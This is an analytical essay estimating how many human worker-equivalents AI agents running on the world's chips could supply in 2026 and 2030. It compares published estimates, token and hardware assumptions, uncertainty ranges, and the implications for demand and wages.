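Measuring AI use by spending avoids one of the worst problems with counting tokens, that the total depends heavily on whether it includes cached input. A bill charges for each kind of token at its own price, and those prices at least roughly reflect the chip time each kind takes. The Neuron lost this advantage by multiplying an estimated number of tokens by a single price, but an estimate based on agents' actual bills would keep it.

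Bills and revenue are also easier to observe than the number of tokens in a day of work, which researchers have measured for only a few kinds of task. And an employer that knowingly spends $36,000 a year on an engineer's tokens presumably expects to gain at least that much. Dividing such spending by salaries therefore gives a rough minimum for how much human work the tokens are worth to the buyer.

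When people use agents heavily, the minimum number of workers found by dividing spending by a salary can be more believable than a count based on tokens. At $0.99 per million, the $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day would buy 2.4 billion tokens. At 3 million to 30 million tokens per worker-day, that is the work of 80 to 800 people. Dividing the same usage, $600,000 a year, by a $200,000 salary gives three people, which is much easier to reconcile with the several-fold rise in the code each contributor ships.

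The choice of salary still matters. The Neuron's $200,000 salary may suit an American software engineer, but 01.me estimates that the world's billion knowledge workers earn $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year, an average of $50,000 to $70,000 each. AI providers' $90 billion in revenue is less than 0.2% of that total. Their customers could have hired 1.3 million to 1.8 million knowledge workers at average pay with the same money.

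## Which assumptions move the answer most

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips alone could run 7 million workers, about 5,400 times the 1,300 that The Neuron estimated for the whole world's chips. Three inputs account for all the difference.

### From 7 million to 1,300

| Input | Epoch AI | The Neuron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference tokens per day | 19 trillion (OpenAI) | 2.4 trillion (world) | 8 |
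| Share that goes to agents | 100% | 3% | 33 |
| Tokens per worker per calendar day | 2.7 million | 55 million | 20 |
| Workers | 7 million | 1,300 | 5,400 |

The tokens per worker are daily averages over 365 days, because the chips run every day. The Neuron's budget of 20 billion tokens a year comes to 55 million a day. Epoch AI's figure is its supply divided by its median count.

The agents' share is the largest of the three factors. It differs mainly because Epoch AI asked how many workers OpenAI's chips could match if they did nothing else, while The Neuron asked how much autonomous work was going on in March 2026. The factor of 20 also comes from a difference in the questions, because The Neuron's figure is the number of tokens a salary would buy.

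The token supply is the only assumption where the dispute is mainly about facts. If agents used all the tokens, at 2.7 million per worker, The Neuron's supply would be enough for 880,000 workers, an eighth of Epoch AI's count. If agents used 3% of the tokens, the count would be 26,000 with The Neuron's supply and 210,000 with Epoch AI's, still an eightfold difference.

The factual disagreement is larger than eightfold, because The Neuron's estimate covers the whole world's chips and the other covers only OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If 40% to 80% of all running chips were used for language models, the world's supply would be roughly four to seven times OpenAI's, and The Neuron's figure would be 30 to 60 times too low.

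It is also doubtful that the 3% describes current use. On OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and humans used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. The two had been level in February, a month before The Neuron's estimate. OpenRouter's customers connect through API keys, so its figures leave out most people who just chat with ChatGPT, and some of its traffic is classed as mixed. But if the true share in March was even 30%, The Neuron's method would have given 13,000 agents.

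The agents' share depends on whether cached tokens count. Agents used 84% of OpenRouter's tokens in August, excluding the mixed category. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache, leaving at most 1.1 trillion tokens of fresh input and output. If none of the human tokens were cached, agents accounted for at most 44% of fresh input and output.

Two estimates can also agree because their differences cancel. The 01.me count of 6.8 million assumes about 58 trillion output tokens a day worldwide, three times Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI. It also assumes each agent writes 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours, three times Epoch AI's figure per worker. The two counts of workers are therefore almost the same, but their agreement doesn't confirm either the token supply or the tokens per worker.

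### Every input acts in proportion

To show the effect of agent overhead separately, we can write the tokens per worker-day as $d = k d_0$, where $d_0$ is what a single direct attempt would take and $k$ is the multiple that an agent really uses. The formula becomes

$$W = \frac{N \times F \times u \times a \times 86{,}400}{c \times k \times d_0}$$

Halving utilisation or doubling $k$ halves the count. Either change alone reduces a count of 7 million workers to 3.5 million, and both together reduce it to 1.75 million.

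Doubling any input therefore changes the answer by the same factor, so the inputs that matter most are those whose uncertainty spans the most doublings. Epoch AI's range for utilisation, 5% to 30%, spans about two and a half doublings, while its range for tokens per worker-day, 240,000 to 8 million, spans about five.

For the same reason, an error of a few percentage points matters most when a share is small. Raising utilisation from 5% to 10% doubles the count, but raising it from 25% to 30% increases it by only a fifth.

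### Combining the ranges

Epoch AI's post gives a sixfold range for utilisation, a sixfold range for FLOP per token and, across its two methods, a 33-fold range for tokens per worker-day. Multiplying these gives a range of about 1,200-fold, which is too wide if the inputs are independent, because all three are then unlikely to be at their best or worst values together.

The usual way to combine independent errors that multiply is to square their logarithms, add them and take the square root. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the ratios of the highest to the lowest value of each input, the ratio for the count is $R$, where

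$$\log R = \sqrt{(\log r_1)^2 + (\log r_2)^2 + (\log r_3)^2}$$

This assumes that each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the ranges are equally likely to contain the true values. With base-10 logarithms,

$$\log R = \sqrt{0.78^2 + 0.78^2 + 1.52^2} \approx 1.88$$

so $R$ is about 76. Squaring gives the widest range most of the influence. The table shows what would happen if somebody found the exact value of one input.

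| Input known exactly | Remaining range |
|---|---|
| None | 76-fold |
| Utilisation | 51-fold |
| FLOP per token | 51-fold |
| Tokens per worker-day | 13-fold |

If OpenAI published the size of GPT-5, the estimate would improve only a little. Including the uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI has (800,000 to 1.4 million) widens the estimate's range only from 76-fold to 78-fold.

Epoch AI's published interval of 400,000 to 300 million spans a factor of 750, ten times wider than this calculation gives. A single missing input could explain the difference only if it had a 150-fold range, and nothing in the post is that uncertain. More likely, as the low end of the interval already suggested, Epoch AI did not treat the quoted ranges as 90% intervals. If each range has only a 72% chance of containing the true value, the same formula gives a 90% interval that spans a factor of 750.

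The interval also extends further above the median (a factor of 43) than below it (a factor of 17.5), probably because of the estimate from thinking speed.

### Long histories count against an agent once

The 76-fold range is calculated as if the inputs were independent, but the length of an agent's history affects two of them. A long history increases the number of tokens used for the same task and lowers utilisation.

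Both effects are real, but it is easy to count the same computing load twice. Suppose a day of work takes 100 requests, each with 1,000 tokens of output, and the input to each request grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the output of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks would then drop from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. This table shows three ways to calculate the change in the number of workers.

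| Supply ÷ worker-day | With 8,000 input tokens | With 128,000 input tokens | Fall in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ÷ output | 20 billion ÷ 100,000 | 500 million ÷ 100,000 | 40-fold |
| All tokens ÷ all tokens | 180 billion ÷ 0.9 million | 65 billion ÷ 12.9 million | 40-fold |
| Output ÷ all tokens | 20 billion ÷ 0.9 million | 500 million ÷ 12.9 million | 570-fold |

If only output tokens are counted, the full effect of long inputs appears in the supply. If all tokens are counted, most of the effect appears in the worker-day, which grows 14-fold, and the rest in the supply. Both methods give the same number of agents. The count in the last row is 14 times too low because the supply, already reduced by the long inputs, is divided by a worker-day that also includes them. For agents that reuse cached input, the correct count falls less than 40-fold.

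Even without double counting, an estimator who treats these inputs as independent will make the range too narrow, because long histories push the count down through both. The formula for two inputs needs an extra term,

$$(\log R)^2 = (\log r_1)^2 + (\log r_2)^2 + 2\rho \,(\log r_1)(\log r_2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their effects on the count. It is 1 if the two always push the count in the same direction by matching amounts, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they always oppose each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between utilisation and tokens per worker-day, the 76-fold range becomes about 150-fold.

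### Larger models can save tokens

A larger model needs more computation for each token, but it may take fewer steps and make fewer mistakes. If it needs four times as much computation per token but a quarter as many tokens for the same work, the number of agents doesn't change.

Epoch AI calculates that, for agents that mostly reread cached text, $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Kimi therefore does more work for the money only on tasks it can do, and only if it needs fewer than five times as many tokens as Claude for the same result.

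Nobody has measured this trade-off across many kinds of work. If it amounts to a correlation of −0.5 between the effects of FLOP per token and tokens per worker-day, the range narrows from 76-fold to 34-fold. Including the correlation for long histories as well widens it back to 76-fold. So 76-fold is a reasonable figure even though the inputs are not independent, because the two correlations happen to cancel.

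Counts of running agents ignore the trade-off. Li and Bye compare only hours, so they estimate that the same hardware provides 11 to 57 times as many full-time workers with an efficient model as with the most capable ones. If the efficient model needs ten times as many hours to finish a typical task, most or all of the advantage at the low end of that range disappears.

### The choice of hardware measure

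The measure used to compare chips can change the answer as much as utilisation does. An Nvidia GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H200. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that it is worth eight H200s in Li's index of agent capacity. On AA-AgentPerf, the speed test from Artificial Analysis, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, 41 times the H200's 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

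The ratio of 41 is probably high for general use. AA-AgentPerf counts only agents that get their answers at a required speed, and NVIDIA chose to publicise results for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at one of several speed levels. An older chip that can barely reach the required speed has to serve very few agents at a time, although it could serve many more at a lower speed.

For older chips, the test supports 01.me's assumption of 15 agents per eight-chip server, or 1.9 per H200. But counting a GB300 as 2.5 H200s, based on arithmetic speed alone, implies that it would run fewer than five agents, and it ran 57.5 in this test. That method therefore misses much of what Blackwell chips such as the GB300 add. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and about 73% of its capacity for agents in Li's index.

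### One definition, three cases

To allow a fair comparison, the low, middle and high cases all estimate how many days of human work the world's AI chips could do each day in mid-2026, on tasks that agents can already do. The estimates cover the chips that companies were using to run language models, and assume that all of them switched to running agents on a leading model. Token counts include only tokens that the model processes in full, so they leave out cached input, both in what the chips can process and in what a day of human work requires.

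| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running language models | 2.2 million | 5 million | 11 million |
| Average load | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Tokens per second per H100-equivalent, with Kimi K2.6 | 5,200 | 8,000 | 12,500 |
| Computation per token, relative to Kimi K2.6 | 9.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Tokens per attempt at a day of work | 8 million | 2.5 million | 0.7 million |
| Attempts per success | 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
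| **Worker-equivalents** | **1.6 million** | **110 million** | **8 billion** |

The chip count is the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, minus those not yet running, doing other work or used for training. The speeds are Epoch AI's results for inputs of 128,000 and 25,000 tokens, reduced by about a third because older chips are worse at agent work than Blackwell. The computation per token is Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, since the sizes of newer leading models are not public.

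For tokens per attempt, the low case uses the top of GPT-5's range on software tasks, and the high case uses the bottom of the range for SemiAnalysis's analyst work. The number of attempts comes from OpenAI's success rates of 25%, 46% and 79% on its researchers' tasks. Most middle values are close to the geometric mean of the low and high values.

The middle case is 16 times Epoch AI's 7 million. It is based on ten times as many inference chips as OpenAI had in 2025, and over four times as many tokens from each H100-equivalent. The token figure is higher because Epoch AI's later work on real hardware gave higher speeds than its first estimate. Idle time and failed attempts, which the 7 million leaves out, cancel about two-thirds of the gain.

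The estimate would reach 1.6 million or 8 billion workers only if six inputs were all at their extremes. Combining the ranges as before gives about 17 million to 730 million workers, a 44-fold spread. If tasks that take more tokens also fail more often, which seems likely, the spread widens to about 60-fold.

Prices suggest that the true number is in the lower part of that range. SemiAnalysis paid roughly $7 to $30 for agents to do work that would take a human analyst a day. At that cost, the AI industry's revenue of $90 billion a year in early 2026 would have paid for 8 million to 35 million worker-days every day. Applying Milkweed's estimate of half an H100-hour per hour of work to the middle case's chips and load gives 21 million.

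Neither check is decisive. Revenue measures what customers bought rather than what the chips could do, and it has grown since early 2026. Milkweed's figure would double if half the token price were profit. Still, tens of millions seems more likely than hundreds of millions.

### What to measure next

Tokens per attempt is the most uncertain input in the table and accounts for about 40% of the spread on a squared logarithmic scale. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* estimates how much electricity AI would need to do large amounts of human work, and it also singles out tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

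But knowing the tokens per attempt exactly would reduce the 44-fold range only to 18-fold, and an exact count of the inference chips would reduce it only to 30-fold. The most useful measurement would be the chip time, including failed attempts, that agents need to produce a day's worth of human work that somebody has checked and accepted. It would replace four rows of the table: chip speed, computation per token, tokens per attempt and number of attempts. Even if the highest estimate of that chip time were three times the lowest, the range for the number of workers would shrink to about eightfold.

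Measuring the chip time needed for each day of accepted work would also account for the correlations between long histories, caching and model size, because all three directly affect chip time. Current estimates are far apart. The middle case implies 46 minutes on an H100-equivalent for each day of accepted work, and Milkweed's figure implies four hours.

AgentX, a test described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, already provides half of the method. It replays recorded coding sessions on real chips, including the pauses, the reuse of cached text and the extra agents the sessions start. It keeps a fixed number of whole sessions running rather than sending unrelated requests, so it measures the speed of the chips and the burden of long histories together.

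However, AgentX replaces the original text with synthetic text of the same length, so its results don't show whether an agent finished its task. To find that out, researchers would need to record sessions on tasks with known human times, have people judge the results, and then replay both the successes and the failures. The tasks would also have to resemble the work employers give agents. Debugging and translation, for example, need very different numbers of tokens, so a sample with too much of either would produce a precise but wrong estimate.

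## How the number could grow by 2030, and whether there would be work for it

The chips of mid-2026 could plausibly run tens of millions of worker-equivalents, and companies are adding chips quickly. On 2 October 2026, Li and Bye estimated that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or almost 2 billion on a cheaper one. They left open whether there would be enough work for that many agents.

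### The chips shipped through 2027

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore estimated how many GB300s projected shipments of this memory could supply, then multiplied that by the number of agents (continuously running sessions of a model) each GB300 can run at once.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that about 30 million to 170 million agents could run on frontier models. Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of that range, with 30 million to 60 million. If the frontier agents never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

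The speed test NVIDIA publicised allows a rough estimate of the hardware needed. If Li and Bye used a figure close to its 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300, 1.9 billion agents would take about 33 million GB300s, and each GB300 would run only one to five agents on a frontier model. At 200 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, those GB300s would need around 90 gigawatts. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could delay some of the chips, and at this scale the delay could be long.

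They also estimated that if only a fifth of these chips' computing power served paying customers at October's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The companies therefore seem to be building for demand several times larger than even this trend would produce.

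The top of the revenue range is twice the bottom, as in the range for Claude Fable 5, so the revenue range is probably based on that model. A fifth of 30 million to 60 million agents is 6 million to 12 million, and each would have to bring in about $440,000 a year. That is $50 per hour of running time, about what an employer might pay a software engineer. At this price, an agent that works no faster than a person saves its user no money, and customers would have little reason to buy millions of them just because they can work more hours.

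Li and Bye conclude that demand might not grow fast enough, which would leave a glut of agents. A glut would affect the wider economy as well as the AI companies. Epoch AI cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

### Projections for 2030

The two projections for 2030 start from the counts that The Neuron and 01.me made in March 2026. The table shows these projections and two forecasts for 2027.

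| Projection | Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bye | Chips shipped through 2027 | 30–170 million, or 1.9 billion on a cheap model | Agents running at once, worldwide |
| AI 2027 | End of 2027 | 1 million at 50 times human speed | Copies on 6% of one company's computing power |
| The Neuron | 2030 | 22 million (9–90 million) | Autonomous agents, worldwide |
| 01.me | 2030 | 1.4 billion | Agents running at once, worldwide |

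The Neuron's range of 9 million to 90 million comes from different assumptions about tokens. Growth from 1,300 agents in 2026 to 22 million in 2030 is a 17,000-fold increase, or more than 11-fold a year. More chips alone can't account for that, because capacity that grows 3.4-fold a year grows only 134-fold in four years.

Much of the increase may come from correcting the starting figure. The Neuron's supply estimate for 2026 fits a rate of 2 million tokens a second per gigawatt. Huang expected new hardware to raise that rate 350-fold. Using the higher rate would leave a 48-fold increase, which new data centres and a larger share of tokens for agents could easily explain.

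01.me projects 1.4 billion digital employees in 2030, 206 times its count for 2026. However, its stated inputs multiply to only about 0.95 billion, or 140 times the 2026 count. That is growth of 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI expects token capacity to grow for a model of fixed size. The corrected projection therefore in effect assumes that chips will keep improving and growing in number as they have, and that an agent in 2030 will need no more computing power than one in 2026.

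The two counts differ by a factor of more than 5,000 for 2026 but only 64 for 2030, as one would expect if The Neuron's starting count was much too low.

Each copy in AI 2027's forecast would think at 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens, so a million copies would produce 670 million tokens a second. 01.me's count for March 2026 assumes almost the same output for the whole world. AI 2027 expects a single company to reach that output with 6% of its computing power, thanks to specialised chips and much more efficient algorithms.

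A million copies running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million people, but the two workforces would be good at different things. A fast copy can finish a year of step-by-step reasoning in about a week, which no number of people can do, but its speed helps little when it has to wait a week for the result of an experiment.

SanDisk and Goldman Sachs expect token output to grow more slowly than 01.me expects the number of agents to grow. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) reports that SanDisk, which makes flash memory, expects the world's output to rise from 5 billion tokens a second in 2026 to 317 billion in 2030. Goldman Sachs forecasts 46 billion a second. If agents used all those tokens, at 10 million per worker-day including cached input, SanDisk's figure would be enough for 2.7 billion workers and Goldman's for 400 million.

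SanDisk based its number on what the infrastructure could support, not on what customers would buy. It also sells storage for AI data centres and has not published its assumptions.

### More chips against more tokens per task

If the number of tokens available grows by a factor $g_T$ each year and the tokens per worker-day grow by $g_d$, then

$$W_{2030} = W_{2026} \times \left(\frac{g_T}{g_d}\right)^4$$

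The table uses 3.4 for $g_T$ and starts from 20 million worker-equivalents in 2026, close to the figure from Milkweed's method.

| Tokens per worker-day | Change in the count by 2030 | Worker-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every year | 2,100-fold | 43 billion |
| Stay the same | 134-fold | 2.7 billion |
| Double every year | 8.4-fold | 170 million |
| Triple every year | 1.65-fold | 33 million |
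| Quadruple every year | 0.52-fold | 10 million |

Four years of rapid construction would therefore add only 13 million workers if each agent's token use tripled every year, but more than 2 billion if it stayed at the 2026 level. A forecast for 2030 depends at least as much on how many tokens each agent uses as on how many chips there are.

The evidence on $g_d$ is mixed. New models need fewer tokens for a given task, but people respond by giving them harder tasks and letting them run longer. Tom's Hardware reports that agents on OpenRouter used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, while people used 2.8 times as many. These figures measure total use, not use per task, and cached tokens account for nearly all of the growth in agents' use relative to people's. Cached tokens take little chip time, so if the total tripled, the number of workers would fall by less than a factor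 of three. For this purpose, it would be better to measure $g_d$ in chip time.

The 3.4 is uncertain too. Li found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually fall towards 3.3-fold a year. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, at 8-fold per chip, and Epoch AI expects the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, to be about 2.2-fold.

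Money could limit growth before technology does. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, up from about $410 billion. If spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would reach almost $6 trillion in 2030. If it grew more slowly, each dollar would have to buy more than twice as much capacity every year for capacity to keep growing 3.4-fold a year.

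Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computing power and investment can probably continue until 2030. It says the most credible reasons they might not are a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

A single company's AI workforce can grow faster than the world's while the company is gaining a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this will stop working once the leading developers have most of them. A forecast that extends OpenAI's or Anthropic's recent growth to 2030 could easily give one company more chips than will exist.

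### Why falling prices don't multiply the count

AI is also getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 a question.

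Multiplying this by the 3.4-fold annual growth in chips gives 44-fold growth a year. Over four years, that would turn 20 million worker-equivalents into 76 trillion, or thousands for every person alive. This calculation is flawed in several ways.

It counts better hardware twice, because a new chip that produces tokens more cheaply both lowers the price of a benchmark score and raises the world's token capacity.

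Prices also include profit, so a developer that cuts its margin makes agents cheaper to hire without making chips run any more of them. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls 66% a quarter when the score is new, and half as fast two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr raised the opposite problem, that investors may be subsidising prices by covering AI companies' losses.

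Suppose cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the yearly fall in price, and lower profit margins for a factor of 2. Software and better models would then account for the remaining factor of 4.3, and only this part could raise the number of agents a given set of chips can run.

Even the 4.3 would apply only to work AI could already do. The 13-fold fall is for a fixed score, so it measures how quickly last year's abilities get cheaper. Agents that take on new kinds of work generally need the newest models, which is why Li's count is so much lower for Claude Fable 5 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the cost of training frontier models has meanwhile risen about 3.5-fold a year.

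Benchmark questions also poorly represent a day of work. Answering one doesn't require using tools, rereading a long history or having a colleague review the result. The cost of a finished, checked piece of work probably falls more slowly than the cost of an answer, though nobody has published a comparable series for it.

### From many agents to large effects on work

Even if the chips of 2030 supply hundreds of millions of worker-equivalents, the effects on human work will be large only if agents can do what employers pay people for, that work can be split among many agents, buyers want the extra output, and people can direct and check the agents' work.

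Agents already do some of the work that employers pay for. One in five American workers say that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor, according to a survey of 1,106 employed adults that Epoch AI and Ipsos published in August 2026. But none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work in November met its standard for an employee. More chips would not add workers for tasks that no model can do.

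Dividing up the work is harder than dividing up the tokens. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence and $n$ agents share the rest, the project takes

$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{n}$$

of its original time. Ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and a million can't quite reach 10. Faster agents would help with the sequential part.

Some work gains even less from extra agents. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that they solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks it would be hard for even billions of copies of today's models to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The data are limited, and his projection to a billion agents goes far beyond the number used in any experiment.

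More activity also doesn't guarantee more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. That is like adding up to 1.8 programmers for each existing one if output is measured by code, but only 0.3 if it is measured by releases. The releases may have been larger or better than before, but someone still had to decide what to build, then test and fix it, and those steps sped up less than writing code did.

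Buyers might not want all the output either. If agents make a market report ten times cheaper and customers respond by ordering three times as many, agents that could write ten times as many will be idle 70% of the time. Demand could grow far more than tenfold for some products, such as software that was too expensive to write before, but a company would still file only one tax return a year.

The last condition is that people can keep up with supervising the agents. If each worker-day of agent time needs half an hour of human attention, the 140 million to 720 million full-time equivalents in Li's estimate would need 9 million to 45 million full-time supervisors. The 8 billion on the cheap model would need 500 million, half of the world's knowledge workers. The economist Christian Catalini, interviewed in a16z crypto's *AI just gave you superpowers*, distinguishes work that AI can automate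 from work that people have to verify. If checking stays slow while agents multiply, extra agents will add very little because there won't be enough people to review their work.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents at much less than their token use suggests. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten would therefore give up four people, which makes the agents used by each of the remaining six worth about two-thirds of a colleague. Their token use implied 80 to 800 colleagues each.

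### Better models, and a few million AI researchers

All four conditions could change by 2030, and the models' abilities are changing fastest. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on research tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If a model becomes good enough to do a kind of work, the number of workers available for it can jump from zero to millions within weeks, faster than any human profession can grow, because the chips are already running.

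AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, partly because whether organisations can use a system depends on much more than its capability. This is a good reason to expect most employers to take years to reorganise, but it applies less to AI companies, which build the agents, already use them heavily and need no outside customer for the work.

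A few million agents that did only AI research could matter more than hundreds of millions spread across the economy. Their effect might be large even if returns diminished steeply. Suppose 2 million agents were doing AI research, which is the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range and about 200 times the staff of the leading AI companies. Suppose also that the pace of research grew as the number of researchers to the power $\lambda$.

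| $\lambda$ | Increase in the pace of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14-fold |
| 0.25 | 3.8-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.7-fold |

Trammell (2026) studied how far research can run in parallel, which $\lambda$ measures here. The title of a July 2026 report from Epoch AI says that limits on parallel research "could delay a technological singularity" even after AI has automated research and development. A singularity usually means runaway progress as AI improves itself. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the AI researchers would less than double the pace of research, and a shortage of chips for experiments could cancel much of that gain.

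AI doesn't yet seem able to supply those researchers. Stewart reports a result of "not yet" from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether frontier models can automate AI research. But the limit on parallel work applies to copies of a given model. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith wonders how much that limit matters when models keep improving. A better model can raise every copy's output, including on steps that must happen in sequence.

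### Who gets scarce chips

If demand does grow, there may be too few chips for all the work agents could do. Providers would then raise prices until some customers stopped buying. Suppose the chips can do the work of 100 million full-time workers, and customers want the work of 300 million at $20 a day per worker. If a third of that work is worth at least $60 a day per worker to the buyers, the price can rise to $60, and the chips will do only the work of those 100 million. Agents would go first to the work with the highest value per hour of chip time, such as programming or AI research, which is not necessarily the work that employs the most people.

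There are already signs of this. Westenberg reports that Amazon raised the price of an H100-hour in one of its rental services from $5.19 in August 2026 to $5.97 in October, although prices for old chips normally fall. The price of achieving a fixed benchmark score was falling even as this hardware became more expensive. Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. It also expects small models to catch up with today's frontier quickly, so these users may be only a little behind.

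The price of chips could eventually help determine wages. Economists such as Pascual Restrepo have modelled an economy in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. People can still earn money there, because using chips for their work would mean taking them away from something else. An employer will pay a person at most what it would cost to have AI do the same work, so for this kind of work the highest possible daily wage is

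$$w = h \times p$$

where $h$ is the chip time that a day of the work takes and $p$ is the price of chip time. At Milkweed's rate of four H100-hours a day and Amazon's October price, that is about $24. If competition for chips drove the price to $50 an hour, it would be $200. Scarcity therefore supports wages in this model, and more efficient agents lower them unless the price of chip time rises enough to compensate.

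The $24 figure does not apply to jobs in 2026, because agents can't do most of them from start to finish. People with skills that agents lack can earn far more, and cheap agents may make those skills more valuable. At the analyst firm described earlier, faster drafting would make client meetings the scarce part of the work.

Once AI could do everything that growth depends on, people and chips would simply add together, as two sources of the same work. With $L$ human workers and $W$ worker-equivalents of AI, people's share of income from this work would be

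$$\frac{L}{L + W}$$

if every worker produced the same amount. With as many AI workers as human ones, people would get half. With nine times as many, they would get a tenth. That wouldn't necessarily make them poorer, since total income would also be much larger, but most of it would go to whoever owned the chips.

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman sees a more immediate threat to wages from spending on data centres, even if agents replace no one. A 200-megawatt AI data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The rest of the American economy has about $700,000 of capital per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs there. Krugman cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and calculates that this capital will employ roughly 10 million fewer workers than it would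 have in other industries. He expects wages to fall as people compete for the remaining jobs, rather than unemployment to rise by 10 million.

The calculation assumes that money for data centres comes out of other investment. If half of that money came from extra saving, the effect would be about half as large. But Krugman's argument doesn't depend on how useful the agents turn out to be. In the glut that Li and Bye describe, agents would take few jobs, but the money for other workplaces would already have been spent on chips.
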